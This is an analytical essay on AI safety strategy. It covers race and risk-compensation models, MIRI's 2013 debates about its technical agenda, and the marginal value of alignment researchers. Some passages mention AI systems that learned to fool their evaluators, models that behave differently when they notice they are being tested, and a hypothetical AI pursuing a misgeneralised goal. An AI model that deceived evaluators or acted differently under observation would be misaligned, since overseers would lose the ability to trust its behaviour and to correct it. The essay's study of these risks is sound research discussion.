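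This is encouraging, but it may reduce the value of extra research, because in the easy world someone would probably find a method anyway. If additional researchers only make a difference in the hard world, where they raise t from 0.1 to 0.2, the average gain across both worlds is 0.005. Multiplying the average rise in t (0.05) by the average g (0.5) would give 0.025, but that overstates the gain because the research helps only in the world where adoption is least likely. The best response might be policy aimed at the hard world, such as rules requiring developers to use even an expensive method.

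Technical work can also raise g directly. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* treats the amount of usefulness lost to a safety measure as one important predictor of its political feasibility, although other factors may matter more. Making an existing alignment method cheaper to run might double the number of companies willing to use it without changing t. A leading developer may even be able to trade technical discoveries for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard, in return, agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. Under some conditions, neither side gains by breaking the pact. The discoveries in that model need not concern safety, but alignment methods seem a natural thing to offer, since the leader also benefits if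 its rival's systems are safe.

The variable g is also crude because it treats adoption as all or nothing. The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe) argues that partial adoption could be worse than none. Companies that take safety research seriously may slow down or turn away profitable contracts, while reckless ones ignore it and pull ahead. In that case, technical progress would do harm unless regulation bound all companies.

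Gan's model supports only part of this. When one of three companies slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing power devoted to capabilities research from 50% to 35%, rather than speeding up. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, though a common rule would lower it to about 6%. The rivals' response depends on the size of the prize Gan assumes. With a smaller prize, they would speed up in response to a small amount of restraint. For the post's conclusion to hold, the most reckless developer's lead would also have to add more risk than the other developers' caution removes, which depends on how far ahead it gets and how much danger the others were adding.

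### Safer methods and bolder developers

People may take more risk when an activity becomes safer. For example, drivers with seatbelts may drive a little faster. This effect, called risk compensation, usually cancels some of the safety benefit but not all of it. Competition could make it worse in AI, because a developer that takes more risk may beat its rivals.

The formal work on this problem goes back to a race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a contest in which the developer with the highest score wins, then avoids a disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Each developer can improve its chance of winning by cutting safety, which encourages the others to cut theirs.

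Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe built a later model to study what happens when technical research succeeds. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates it with a hypothetical case in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every relevant company and government, yet several years later the systems in use are as risky as before. In the model, there is a highest performance that developers can reach at each level of safety. The breakthrough raises it, so developers can either make systems safer at the same performance or get more performance at the old level of risk. If they all choose more performance to keep up with one another, they can cancel out the whole safety benefit.

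The result is different when developers already operate at a performance boundary, where further performance would be prohibitively expensive. They can't trade the safety gain for more performance, so risk falls. Modeling Cooperation draws the odd conclusion that safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already pushing performance as far as it will go. Companies that have been holding back may be tempted by a small safety improvement to push performance further. The model leaves out the possibility that a safety breakthrough also helps developers push the boundary outwards, which would let them trade away some of the safety gain again.

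Krueger describes a similar danger with a single system. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it does not do what people want. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and its owner gains a strong incentive to deploy it. He calls this stage the "ditch of danger". The owner keeps the profit while everyone shares the existential risk, so the owner may deploy too early even without a rival.

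A safety improvement can increase the risk of disaster if it leads a state to deploy a more dangerous technology. Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a weapon, with a 2% chance of disaster, or a more powerful version with a 20% chance, and it chooses the cautious one. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful version to 10%, and the state decides that the advantage is now worth it. The chance of disaster has risen from 2% to 10%. If the researchers had reduced it to 1%, everyone would have been safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a result of this kind for races between states. They find that when competitors are not deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

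For AI companies, reversal, where better safety research raises the risk, looks like the less likely outcome. Modeling Cooperation treats it as an edge case that is highly unlikely in practice. In the model of Trager and his co-authors, it requires an improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. In Gan's model, too, better safety research always lowers the risk in the cases he reports, but faster racing cancels part of the gain. If safety research becomes 25% more productive and companies keep their old pace, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. The companies instead raise the share of computing power they devote to capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tested, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain. Those figures would justify discounting the benefit of technical research by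 about a third, but not abandoning the research.

The discount depends on how much developers gain from being slightly ahead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. Gan's numbers show the same pattern. If arriving early matters half as much for winning the prize, the companies use about 8% of their computing power on capabilities and the risk is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they use 95% and the risk is 81%. Policy that makes second place more tolerable might therefore protect the gains from technical work as well as lower the risk directly.

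Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move and their own position, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the assumption that how much risk people take depends on competition as well as on their general attitude to risk. But a game played by individuals is weak evidence about how companies with boards, investors and regulators behave. In its discussion of the information model, *Information in risky technology races* warns readers not to change their views too much because of any one model.

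Some policies could change from helpful to harmful as technical research advances. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A parameter, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. In the paper's main example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power used for them. Doubling the computing power used for both then multiplies a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster by about 0.71 if θ is 2, and by about 1.19 if θ is 0.5. For identical competitors, making computing power more expensive therefore increases safety only if θ is above 1. A tax on computing power could be sensible today but become counterproductive if researchers found safety methods that kept working as systems improved. Officials would need technical researchers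 to tell them whether θ was above or below 1.

A legal limit on capabilities would act much like the performance boundary in the model by Trager and his co-authors, because developers could not trade a safety improvement for more performance. This suggests that limits and alignment research are complements. But a strong limit also leaves less risk for research to remove. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research reduces the risk from 75% to 44% while companies race, but only from 5.8% to 3.5% under a common rule that sets the pace for all of them. The rule still depends on safety research, because the companies in Gan's model would gain nothing by slowing down, even together, if researchers learned nothing during the delay.

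## Why have people attack the technical problems directly?

A pause in AI development helps only if people use it to learn how to make AI safe, and in 2013 hardly anyone was trying to. MIRI ended that year with five full-time employees, according to its *2013 in Review*. Four ran the organisation and one, Yudkowsky, did research. That October he and Muehlhauser defended their plans to three sceptical visitors, in a conversation whose transcript MIRI (2014) published. The visitors were Jacob Steinhardt, a computer science student at Stanford; Dario Amodei, a biophysicist there who now heads Anthropic; and Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell. Yudkowsky argued that MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem and he did not expect that to change.

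He had no firm theory of why other people neglected the problem. He said that if the US National Security Agency turned out to have a big Friendly AI project, he would have been wrong about the neglect. The argument from neglect gets weaker as more people work on the problem. AI companies and non-profits now employ many alignment researchers, so the argument holds only if most of them are working on something other than the real problem, as Yudkowsky believed by 2021.

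Most of Muehlhauser's reasons did not depend on MIRI building a safe system itself. He wanted research results to be available before anyone needed them. He expected that some strategic questions could be answered only by people trying to build safe systems. In his experience, mathematics attracted bright young people and academics in a way that strategy did not. He also thought people who know the technical details reason better about safety. There was little evidence for or against any of this in 2013, but there is some now.

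### Results on hand before anyone needs them

Muehlhauser argued that humanity will be better off if more safety research already exists when human-level AI is near. Yudkowsky was less hopeful, and had never expected to make an AI project's system safe by handing over results thirty years later. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

Events have supported part of each view. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was ready in time, since Leike, Paul Christiano and others published its modern form in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers make no comparable use of the mathematics from MIRI's 2013 workshops when they train models. Having results ready was therefore useful mainly for the kind of system that companies went on to build. MIRI had a fair idea of what kind that would be. Muehlhauser told the visitors that the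 fastest route to human-level AI was probably a "massive kluge of machine learning" and narrow algorithms. MIRI worked on something else because it doubted that anyone could make such a system safe. It is unclear whether feedback training has reduced existential risk, because it also made language models more profitable.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had contributed to the decision theory that MIRI studied, doubted that more safety research always helps. Muehlhauser had asked him whether he would prefer an AI that had received 120 points of safety effort to one that had received 40, and Wei Dai thought the answer was unclear. An AI that was indifferent to people might kill them, but one whose goals were almost right might keep them alive in terrible conditions. Muehlhauser took the point seriously and expected people to learn how likely such a near miss was by trying to build a safe system.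 They have not learned this yet. Wei Dai's worry seems to be a stronger argument against deploying half-finished work than against doing the research, although a company with a half-finished method may well deploy it.

### What the attempts have revealed

Muehlhauser compared MIRI to a start-up whose founders should plan for a while and then build something, because building teaches them things that more planning would not. He hoped to learn how hard it is to make an AI safe compared with making it at all, how many people could share the work, and whether developers could add safety to an existing system or had to design for it from the beginning. When Wei Dai asked what the workshops had revealed about strategy so far, Muehlhauser answered that they had revealed very little.

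The failure of MIRI's later technical projects changed its strategy, as Muehlhauser had predicted, but outsiders should learn less from it about how hard alignment is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that a team of MIRI's size would fail 70% of the time if it is easy and 99% of the time if it is hard. MIRI's failure then raises the probability that alignment is hard from 50% to 59%. A large field might fail only 10% of the time in the easy case, and its failure would raise the probability to 91%. So a small effort reveals little about the problem's difficulty unless it succeeds.

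Steinhardt suggested in October 2013 that the more technical safety work people do, the later in a system's development somebody can apply it, and that designing for safety from the beginning takes the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade the builders early. Feedback training comes late in development, after the model has already learned from a vast amount of text. It gives developers considerable control over how the model behaves, so they can evidently add good behaviour late. But they can't yet reliably check what the model is aiming at, so nobody knows whether they can also add good aims at that stage.

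Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that it was extremely difficult to separate out any part of the problem for other people to work on. Experiments on existing models have since proved easy to divide among many teams, but they may not address the hard part of the problem.

Most of these answers came from people who studied learning systems, some of whom worked at companies that sold the results. This supports Muehlhauser's view that practical attempts inform strategy. It supports the claim that alignment needs dedicated technical researchers less strongly, because people improving a product might have learned some of the same things.

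### People who came for the mathematics

Muehlhauser cited Christiano as an example of how technical work can bring strategists into the field. Christiano had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and written a paper on quantum money with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson before he was 20. He first became interested in the subject through the puzzle of how to confine an AI cryptographically. After more than 200 hours of conversation with Carl Shulman, he had become, in Muehlhauser's view, one of its most useful strategists. Muehlhauser thought focusing on technical research might eventually do more for strategy than focusing on strategy itself.

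Later careers fit this prediction. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and in 2024 became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Soares used MIRI's list of recommended courses to improve his mathematics and got into a workshop in 2013. He later led MIRI and co-wrote its book for the general public. But these are the successes that people remember, and nobody has counted the recruits who went on to make AI more powerful. Wei Dai expected that some would, since a person who enjoys working on alignment may well enjoy that work too. He also asked why MIRI did not recruit strategists directly, for instance by holding workshops on strategy. All five of its workshops in 2013 were on technical topics, so its experience cannot show that mathematics was a better way to find strategists than recruiting them directly.

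The workshops had less success with established academics. Of the 35 researchers who attended, 15 had a PhD and only three were assistant professors or more senior. The December workshop led to seven technical reports, but participants did less independent work afterwards than Muehlhauser had hoped. The leading researchers he talked to most often complained that MIRI's work was not formal enough, or not clear enough for the effort they were willing to spend on it.

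Steinhardt gave a different diagnosis in a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised. He thought culture and communication separated MIRI from other researchers more than any long chain of argument did. He would have started the argument with the harm that badly engineered systems do and people's growing reliance on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted something in that style, but some people were not excited about it.

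The October visitors had already argued with Yudkowsky about how to present problems to academics. In the list of disagreements that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt and Amodei hold that a description in English is enough, because academics can formalise a problem once they understand it. Yudkowsky expected that MIRI would have to make a problem so precise that it was half or even 80% solved before anyone else could take it on. In 2016 Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and three colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained its problems largely in English, using the example of a cleaning robot. It became one of the field's standard references, so the visitors seem to have been right on this point.

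Muehlhauser also concluded from the first year that the people who made the most progress were those thinking about Friendly AI. Many of MIRI's problems could pass as ordinary problems in logic or economics, and he had found earlier academic work on every one of them. But researchers who treated a problem as ordinary mathematics could spend all day on something very close to what MIRI needed and still produce nothing useful to it. This directly supports the dedication claim, though the support would be stronger if someone else had judged the progress. For most of the review, Muehlhauser defined Friendly AI research as whatever Yudkowsky considered Friendly AI research, so people who shared Yudkowsky's perspective were bound to do well by that standard. Amodei had objected to the same circularity in October, when Yudkowsky's main evidence that academics lacked the necessary skills was that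 they reasoned poorly about Friendly AI.

### Were these the right problems?

Muehlhauser argues that people who reason about a technology without studying its details make mistakes that those details would expose. His example from nanotechnology was "grey goo", a swarm of self-replicating machines that consumes everything. It seems like the greatest danger to people who haven't worked through the physics, which shows that it is easier to avoid than some others. His example from AI was a proposal Karnofsky had discussed for a system that works like a map application: it would calculate and display a plan, and a person would decide whether to carry it out.

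Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that people would follow an AI system's plans without understanding them. If someone asked for a facility to produce a malaria cure, the design might include a small AI that the system had labelled as making the cure more efficient, and the explanation might be too long for anyone to follow. Amodei replied that the operators could ask the system to predict what would happen with and without that component. Yudkowsky answered that somebody might already have stopped the system from predicting more than a year ahead, believing this made it safer. Karnofsky wanted to know whether MIRI was worrying about the right kind of system, and did not claim that his own design was safe.

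MIRI was weak on some of the details that turned out to matter. Yudkowsky said during the conversation that neural networks had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. Every leading AI model is now a neural network. If knowing the details helps people think better about safety, then by 2013 the most useful details were the ones Steinhardt knew.

Yudkowsky did better at explaining how goals go wrong. He imagined an AI that appears to make people happy and at first can do so only by making them smile. Its programmers watch it succeed 10,000 times. Then it becomes powerful enough to fill the world with pictures of smiling faces, and it does that instead. Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible, because a system with such a brittle understanding of the world would never become powerful. Yudkowsky said that the AI would understand the difference between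 happy people and pictures of smiles perfectly well, and that the programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood. A system can discover that a belief is false when its predictions fail, but nothing comparable shows it that its goal is wrong.

Small versions of this failure have since appeared. One is the agent that seemed to have learned to collect a coin. Yudkowsky had warned that if an AI learned what people approve of, it would also learn every way of fooling them, and the systems that learned to convince their evaluators are even closer to what he feared.

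The visitors were right about other things. Yudkowsky doubted that an AI would naturally learn concepts that depend on human values. His example was whether Terri Schiavo, an American woman who spent years in a persistent vegetative state, was still a person. Steinhardt expected an AI to learn such concepts just to predict what people will do, and language models now discuss cases like hers fluently. Steinhardt added that nothing would automatically connect the concept to the system's actions, and most alignment research is now about that connection. Yudkowsky also guessed that a question-answering system without its own goals would take fifty years longer to develop than Friendly AI. Useful question-answering systems arrived while alignment was still unsolved, though whether they are free of goals is debatable, and developers soon turned them into agents.

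Amodei thought much of the disagreement was about transparency, meaning how easily people can see what a system is doing internally and how much effort developers put into finding out. Yudkowsky agreed that if alignment proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. He predicted that developers would first find something that works and only afterwards try to understand it, which is roughly how companies have developed language models.

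Karnofsky objected mainly to the timing. He accepted that some of the philosophical problems were real but thought they might be almost impossibly hard. He wanted to wait for better AI, which would help researchers with the work and give them something to experiment on, rather than rely on pure theory. Yudkowsky feared that by then AI might be progressing too fast to leave any time for the work. Karnofsky was right about the value of experiments, since researchers have learned most of what they know about misaligned models from them. But Leike and Christiano entered the field years before there were language models worth studying, and their experience suggests that it was useful to have people in place early, even if it was less useful to have them prove theorems.

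### Could a small team know that it had succeeded?

Karnofsky also told Yudkowsky that the problem was too big for a team that MIRI trained itself and needed a large and varied academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky would have liked this too, but he could not see how everyone could know how to build a safe AI without somebody having built an unsafe one five years earlier. He estimated that only a tenth of the work concerned an AI's goals. The rest was building the AI itself to an unusually rigorous standard, and a careless developer could use the knowledge this work produced. Karnofsky answered that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it.

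An objection that circulated on LessWrong extends the same idea. If a small group can solve the problem in a few decades, a large part of the AI research community could probably solve it in a fraction of the time, and that community will become more willing to try as advanced AI gets visibly closer. The field has grown as AI has advanced. But a thousand people who start late can replace ten who start early only if the work can be divided well among them, and that may not be true of the part Yudkowsky cared about.

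Wei Dai had a deeper worry about small teams. Safe AI, as MIRI conceived it, depended on new answers to philosophical questions such as what human values are, and nobody can become confident in new philosophical ideas quickly. He asked Yudkowsky how the rest of a team would catch its only philosopher's mistakes. He thought this problem made safe AI even harder to achieve than it looked and strengthened the case for alternatives, such as slowing AI down while using embryo selection or cloning to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, who could then work on the problem.

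Comparing such alternatives was a job for strategists, and Wei Dai thought there were far too few of them. Muehlhauser gave his usual answer, that new insights took too many resources to produce. He thought even *Superintelligence* might contain nothing new to insiders. Yudkowsky and Shulman had known some of the arguments in MIRI's unwritten backlog for five years or more. Wei Dai found this crazy. He argued that if two or three people had done the thinking but could not write it up, everyone else would have to repeat it. He also thought his own blog posts showed that publishable strategy was not so hard to produce.

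Muehlhauser and Wei Dai disagreed partly because Muehlhauser was counting ideas that would be new to Yudkowsky and Shulman, while Wei Dai was counting ideas that would be new to everybody else. Wei Dai's count mattered more for a field that later needed to persuade governments.

Twelve years later Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that MIRI's plan to build a world-altering AI had been a bad one on the evidence available at the time, even if alignment had turned out to be easy. He gave five reasons:

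1. MIRI was relying on its own untested metaethics, that is, its own account of what moral claims are and what makes them true.
2. A small team could not expect to find every hidden safety problem. If it was careful it would never dare to launch its AI, which made the plan pointless, and if it did launch, that would be reckless.
3. Success would have given a few people the power to change or destroy the world.
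4. Most of the world would not have trusted MIRI with this power, so MIRI would have had to break widely held moral rules.
5. The plan predictably inspired others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get attention and money.

Steven Byrnes replied, partly as devil's advocate, that the fifth point confuses two activities. Yudkowsky's talks and introductions may well have encouraged DeepMind's founders, but they were separate from MIRI's plan to build an AI, and either could have happened without the other. DeepMind probably saw MIRI as a safety group, not a rival. Byrnes accepted that the other four points describe terrible features of the situation. But he thought that anyone who builds such a system will face them, including an international project, and that somebody will build one eventually. He therefore thought the plan should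 be compared with the alternatives. He doubted that more geniuses would help, because he thought existing ones had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

Others who replied questioned whether this had been MIRI's plan. One person who had spent years around its researchers remembered the plan as making technical progress, building a large public field that could contribute, and helping key decision-makers think more clearly. But Yudkowsky had said in a video from 2011 or earlier that he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build it, an aim that the 2013 mission statement softened.

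Wei Dai's second point bears most directly on technical research, and he supported it with an example from cryptography. Specialists have published proofs that a protocol is secure, and other specialists have checked them, but years later somebody has broken the protocol because the proof was wrong about what an attacker could do. A small team working quickly and in secret would have much less protection from its own mistakes. A critic answered that cryptographers still build systems that are very probably secure, so confidence is possible even when checking is difficult. That is true, but cryptographers gain this confidence by letting many outsiders attack their work for years. MIRI moved away from this approach in 2018, when it decided to keep most new results private unless it had a reason to release them.

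Nearly all of this is an argument against a small group building and launching an AI. It is a much weaker argument against a group that publishes methods for others to test, since that group takes no power for itself and does not have to be sure that it is right. If anything, the example from cryptography implies that alignment needs more dedicated researchers, many of them employed to find flaws in the others' proposals.

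### What counts as attacking the problem

To Yudkowsky, attacking the problems directly means starting from the finished system and working backwards. In October 2013 he said that people who do not know what a safe AI would look like with unlimited computing power can only pile up makeshift fixes, like programmers who write a theorem prover without knowing how an ideal one would work. This reasoning underlies agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how ideal agents should reason, make decisions and modify themselves.

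MIRI's best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle, addressed alignment only indirectly. Yudkowsky said the obstacle might never arise in a real AI, and that he valued it because it was precise enough for other people to start thinking about how a system reasons about itself. He was correcting Steinhardt, who had assumed that MIRI studied it because any safe design would run into it, and he was surprised at how often he had to explain this. MIRI had chosen the problem partly because people could make progress on it, which is close to what Yudkowsky later criticized others for doing.

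In 2021 Yudkowsky accused most alignment researchers of avoiding the hard part, though he exempted a few, including Christiano and Armstrong. He thought Chris Olah's interpretability work might be a step towards something important, but expected it to achieve far too little and to come far too late. He also considered any safe approach useless if it took more than two years longer than an unsafe one.

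Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, replied that work on existing neural networks was the direct attack on the problem. He wrote that MIRI had chosen research with only an indirect bearing on alignment, and that he kept having to tell anxious newcomers they did not need to master decision theory first. Almost every researcher he knew outside MIRI's core thought it possible to align systems built with current methods, even if it was very hard. Shimi later apologised for the tone of his reply, but not its substance. The agreement among researchers he knew is weak evidence, because people who think an approach is hopeless rarely make a career of it. Several others pointed out that Yudkowsky had claimed people would almost certainly fail, not that success was impossible.

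One participant compared Yudkowsky to someone who wants to cure ageing and meets a crowd of newcomers offering radiotherapy for cancer. Another, Vaniver, imagined trying to build a bridge to the moon. Stronger metal makes a taller tower, and each tower looks like progress, but the moon moves and no bridge will ever reach it. The two sides disagree about whether aligning a far more capable system is a different kind of problem from aligning a present one, and both comparisons assume that it is.

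Yudkowsky had given the visitors his reason for this assumption in 2013. If 1,000 items drawn from a well-mixed barrel were all good, he would accept that the chance of the next one being bad was less than 1 in 1,000. But an AI's first action with vastly greater abilities does not come from the same barrel as its tests. Steinhardt replied that a system must constantly cope with change to work at all, so a capable one will already be robust. Models that notice when they are being tested and then behave differently support Yudkowsky's view, since tests on them no longer sample ordinary use. They also support Shimi's, because researchers discovered the problem by working on existing models and can now try to fix it there. It might be reasonable to count work as a direct attack if its author can say why the result should still hold when the system is much more capable. This standard includes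 some experiments and excludes some theorems.

Agent foundations has been of little use in today's AI systems. In 2021, one researcher who believed he was working on the core of the problem said that none of the field's decision theory had helped him. Wei Dai wrote in 2025 that it was lucky Yudkowsky's ideas for building a safe AI were so far from working, because MIRI might have been tempted to launch one if they had come close. The approach has been better at describing problems than solving them. For example, the 2015 paper on corrigibility gave the field a standard name for a property that developers want but still cannot guarantee.

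MIRI's current focus on policy reflects a judgement about time at least as much as one about the mathematics. In 2024, it said it had become more pessimistic about technical alignment research of any kind succeeding unless policy gave the field more time. In a 2025 argument with Wei Dai, a technical researcher said that even very successful governance only provides more time, so the final solution still has to be technical. If a halt lasted for decades, slow theoretical work of the kind MIRI began in 2013 could again be a sensible use of people.

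## How much does one more full-time researcher add?

When MIRI had one full-time researcher, hiring another would have doubled its research staff. Someone who starts working on alignment now joins hundreds of others, and her value depends on how much she adds to their work.

### Lone geniuses and large projects

Hallquist (2013), in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, asked why Yudkowsky thought a small organisation could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. Part of his answer was "lone genius bias", the tendency to credit a few brilliant individuals with progress that took many people. The philosopher Saul Kripke claimed he often met people who thought Einstein had invented the atom bomb. Einstein contributed a piece of theory in 1905, but other physicists had to do a fair amount of basic science before anyone could conceive of the bomb, and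 the project to build it involved over 100,000 people. Hallquist also noted that more and more Nobel Prizes have several winners and that single-author scientific papers have almost disappeared, though he allowed that some author lists may have grown because researchers game citation counts.

Yudkowsky argued that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. He saw no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite a vast increase in scientists, and concluded that an extra decade is worth much more than extra people. Hallquist agreed that time matters more than numbers, since twice as many researchers rarely solve a problem twice as fast. But he suspected that the remaining problems get harder as a field solves the easy ones. If so, a field needs more people each decade just to maintain its pace, and the added people may be contributing even when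 progress doesn't speed up. Muehlhauser replied that this varies by field. Progress seemed much harder in physics than in 1940 and somewhat harder in logic, while psychology might have become easier because it had better tools. Alignment may now resemble psychology, since researchers have only recently had capable models to experiment on.

Hallquist's view implies that a dedicated researcher should not expect to solve alignment alone but can be useful without being a genius. If Yudkowsky was right, a typical recruit adds very little and an exceptional one adds a great deal. Recruiting many people could still make sense, because nobody can reliably identify the exceptional ones in advance. If one recruit in 500 is exceptional, a group of 100 has an 18% chance of including at least one.

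*The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* defends the older view and quotes John Steinbeck's claim that "Nothing was ever created by two men." According to a compromise that has circulated on LessWrong, a few people find the right way to think about a subject, and many others then work out its implications in parallel. If so, the value of an ordinary recruit depends on whether alignment has reached the later stage. Researchers disagree about that, for much the same reasons they disagree about whether experiments on current models address the real problem.

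### Do small teams make the discoveries?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, tested the idea on more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. *Nature* published the final version in 2019. They gave each work a disruption score,

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later works that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite its references but not the work itself. A paper that makes its predecessors irrelevant scores close to 1. A paper that later authors always cite alongside its predecessors scores close to −1.

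As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Some of this reflects the kinds of work that different people do, but nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and his co-authors compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes.

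Small teams' higher D scores may be largely an error of measurement, so they may not be good news for a lone alignment researcher. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, examined about 47 million papers and found that larger teams cite more references, which lowers D automatically. Suppose ten later papers cite a paper that has one reference. If two of them also cite the reference, and 20 other papers cite only the reference, D is (8 − 2)/30, or 0.2. Now suppose the same paper had listed many references, so that six of the ten also cite at least one of them, and 90 other papers cite only the references. D falls to (4 − 6)/100, or −0.02, although the paper's contribution is the same.

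Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from the papers of larger teams until their reference lists were about as long as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size. They also devised a score that compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. This score rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more, and it separates prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than D does. It is probably also biased, since a heavily cited paper will tend to outscore most of its references, and large teams attract more citations. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author makes a paper more disruptive.

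Neither result transfers easily to alignment. Wu and colleagues found exceptions to their pattern in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, which their data did not cover. More importantly, the studies concern the size of teams, not of fields. Six hundred researchers could work in six large groups or 200 small ones, so the studies bear on how a newcomer should work rather than on whether the field needs her. Wu and colleagues also found in 2017 that small teams with government grants were no more disruptive than large teams. They suggest that the cause may be cautious reviewers or the duty to deliver what a proposal promised. This finding relies on the disputed score, but it is a reason for funders to be careful about paying dedicated researchers to carry out fixed plans.

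### Logarithmic returns

A common model of diminishing returns assumes that the value of a field's research grows as ln(n), the natural logarithm of the number of researchers. The second researcher then adds ln(2) − ln(1), or 0.69. The 601st adds ln(601) − ln(600), or 0.0017, which is about 400 times less. Every doubling adds the same value, so going from 600 researchers to 1,200 adds as much as going from one to two.

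To interpret these units, we need to know how much a doubling is worth. Suppose that doubling a field of 600 would lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The 601st researcher would then lower it by 0.0024 of a percentage point, or one chance in about 42,000. With eight billion people alive, that is about 190,000 lives saved in expectation. So the next researcher's work can still be valuable even after a steep fall in marginal value.

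The formula fails for the first researcher. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first person would be infinitely valuable, whereas in reality one person working alone on a hard problem may get nowhere. We can fix this by using ln(1 + n/k), where k sets how large a field gets before returns fall off noticeably. If k is 100, the first researcher adds 0.010 and the 601st adds 0.0014, about a seventh as much. The two formulas give similar results for a field of 600 but very different ones for a field of one. Even the new formula lacks the slow start of the S-curve used by Rozendal and colleagues, because its returns diminish from the first person onwards.

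Both formulas also treat researchers as interchangeable. Fellowships in AI safety research expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. But senior researchers who could supervise the graduates are scarce, so employers look for people who can work with little guidance. Someone who takes a job that an almost equally good applicant would have filled adds only the difference between their work and that applicant's. A good research manager may let an organisation hire several juniors it otherwise could not use, and so add much more than one person's work.

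The formulas also don't distinguish between subproblems. One project used a language model to sort papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. It labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations and nine on control. If each topic had its own logarithmic returns and all topics mattered equally, the tenth paper on control would be worth about 70 times as much as the 658th on interpretability. The real gap must be smaller, because much safety research appears only in preprints, company reports and blog posts. But a new researcher who picks a neglected topic may still add far more than the field-wide average.

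### How many people do the work already?

In 2023 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. According to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, about three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest did strategy, other governance research or advocacy.

A more detailed count from September 2025 gave totals of about 620 technical and 489 non-technical AI safety workers, in full-time equivalents. Its compiler found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The same person's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so the technical workforce had roughly doubled in three years while the non-technical workforce had grown almost fivefold.

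The total may be too low or too high. It includes only 15 technical workers at OpenAI, though press reports put the safety staff there at around 200. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said that his group had about 18 technical researchers, not the ten listed. But the list includes one organisation twice, and someone at a Cambridge institute with 25 people on the list thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on relevant topics. The count also misses several Chinese groups and many academics who work on safety without calling it that. This omission matters more every year. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the main conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had such a link, although some of the others may have little to do with existential risk.

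In spring 2026, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for a reliable headcount for the year. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated from AI companies' staffing that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But "safety" staff at a company can include people who moderate content or handle abuse, so such figures are a poor guide to how many work on alignment.

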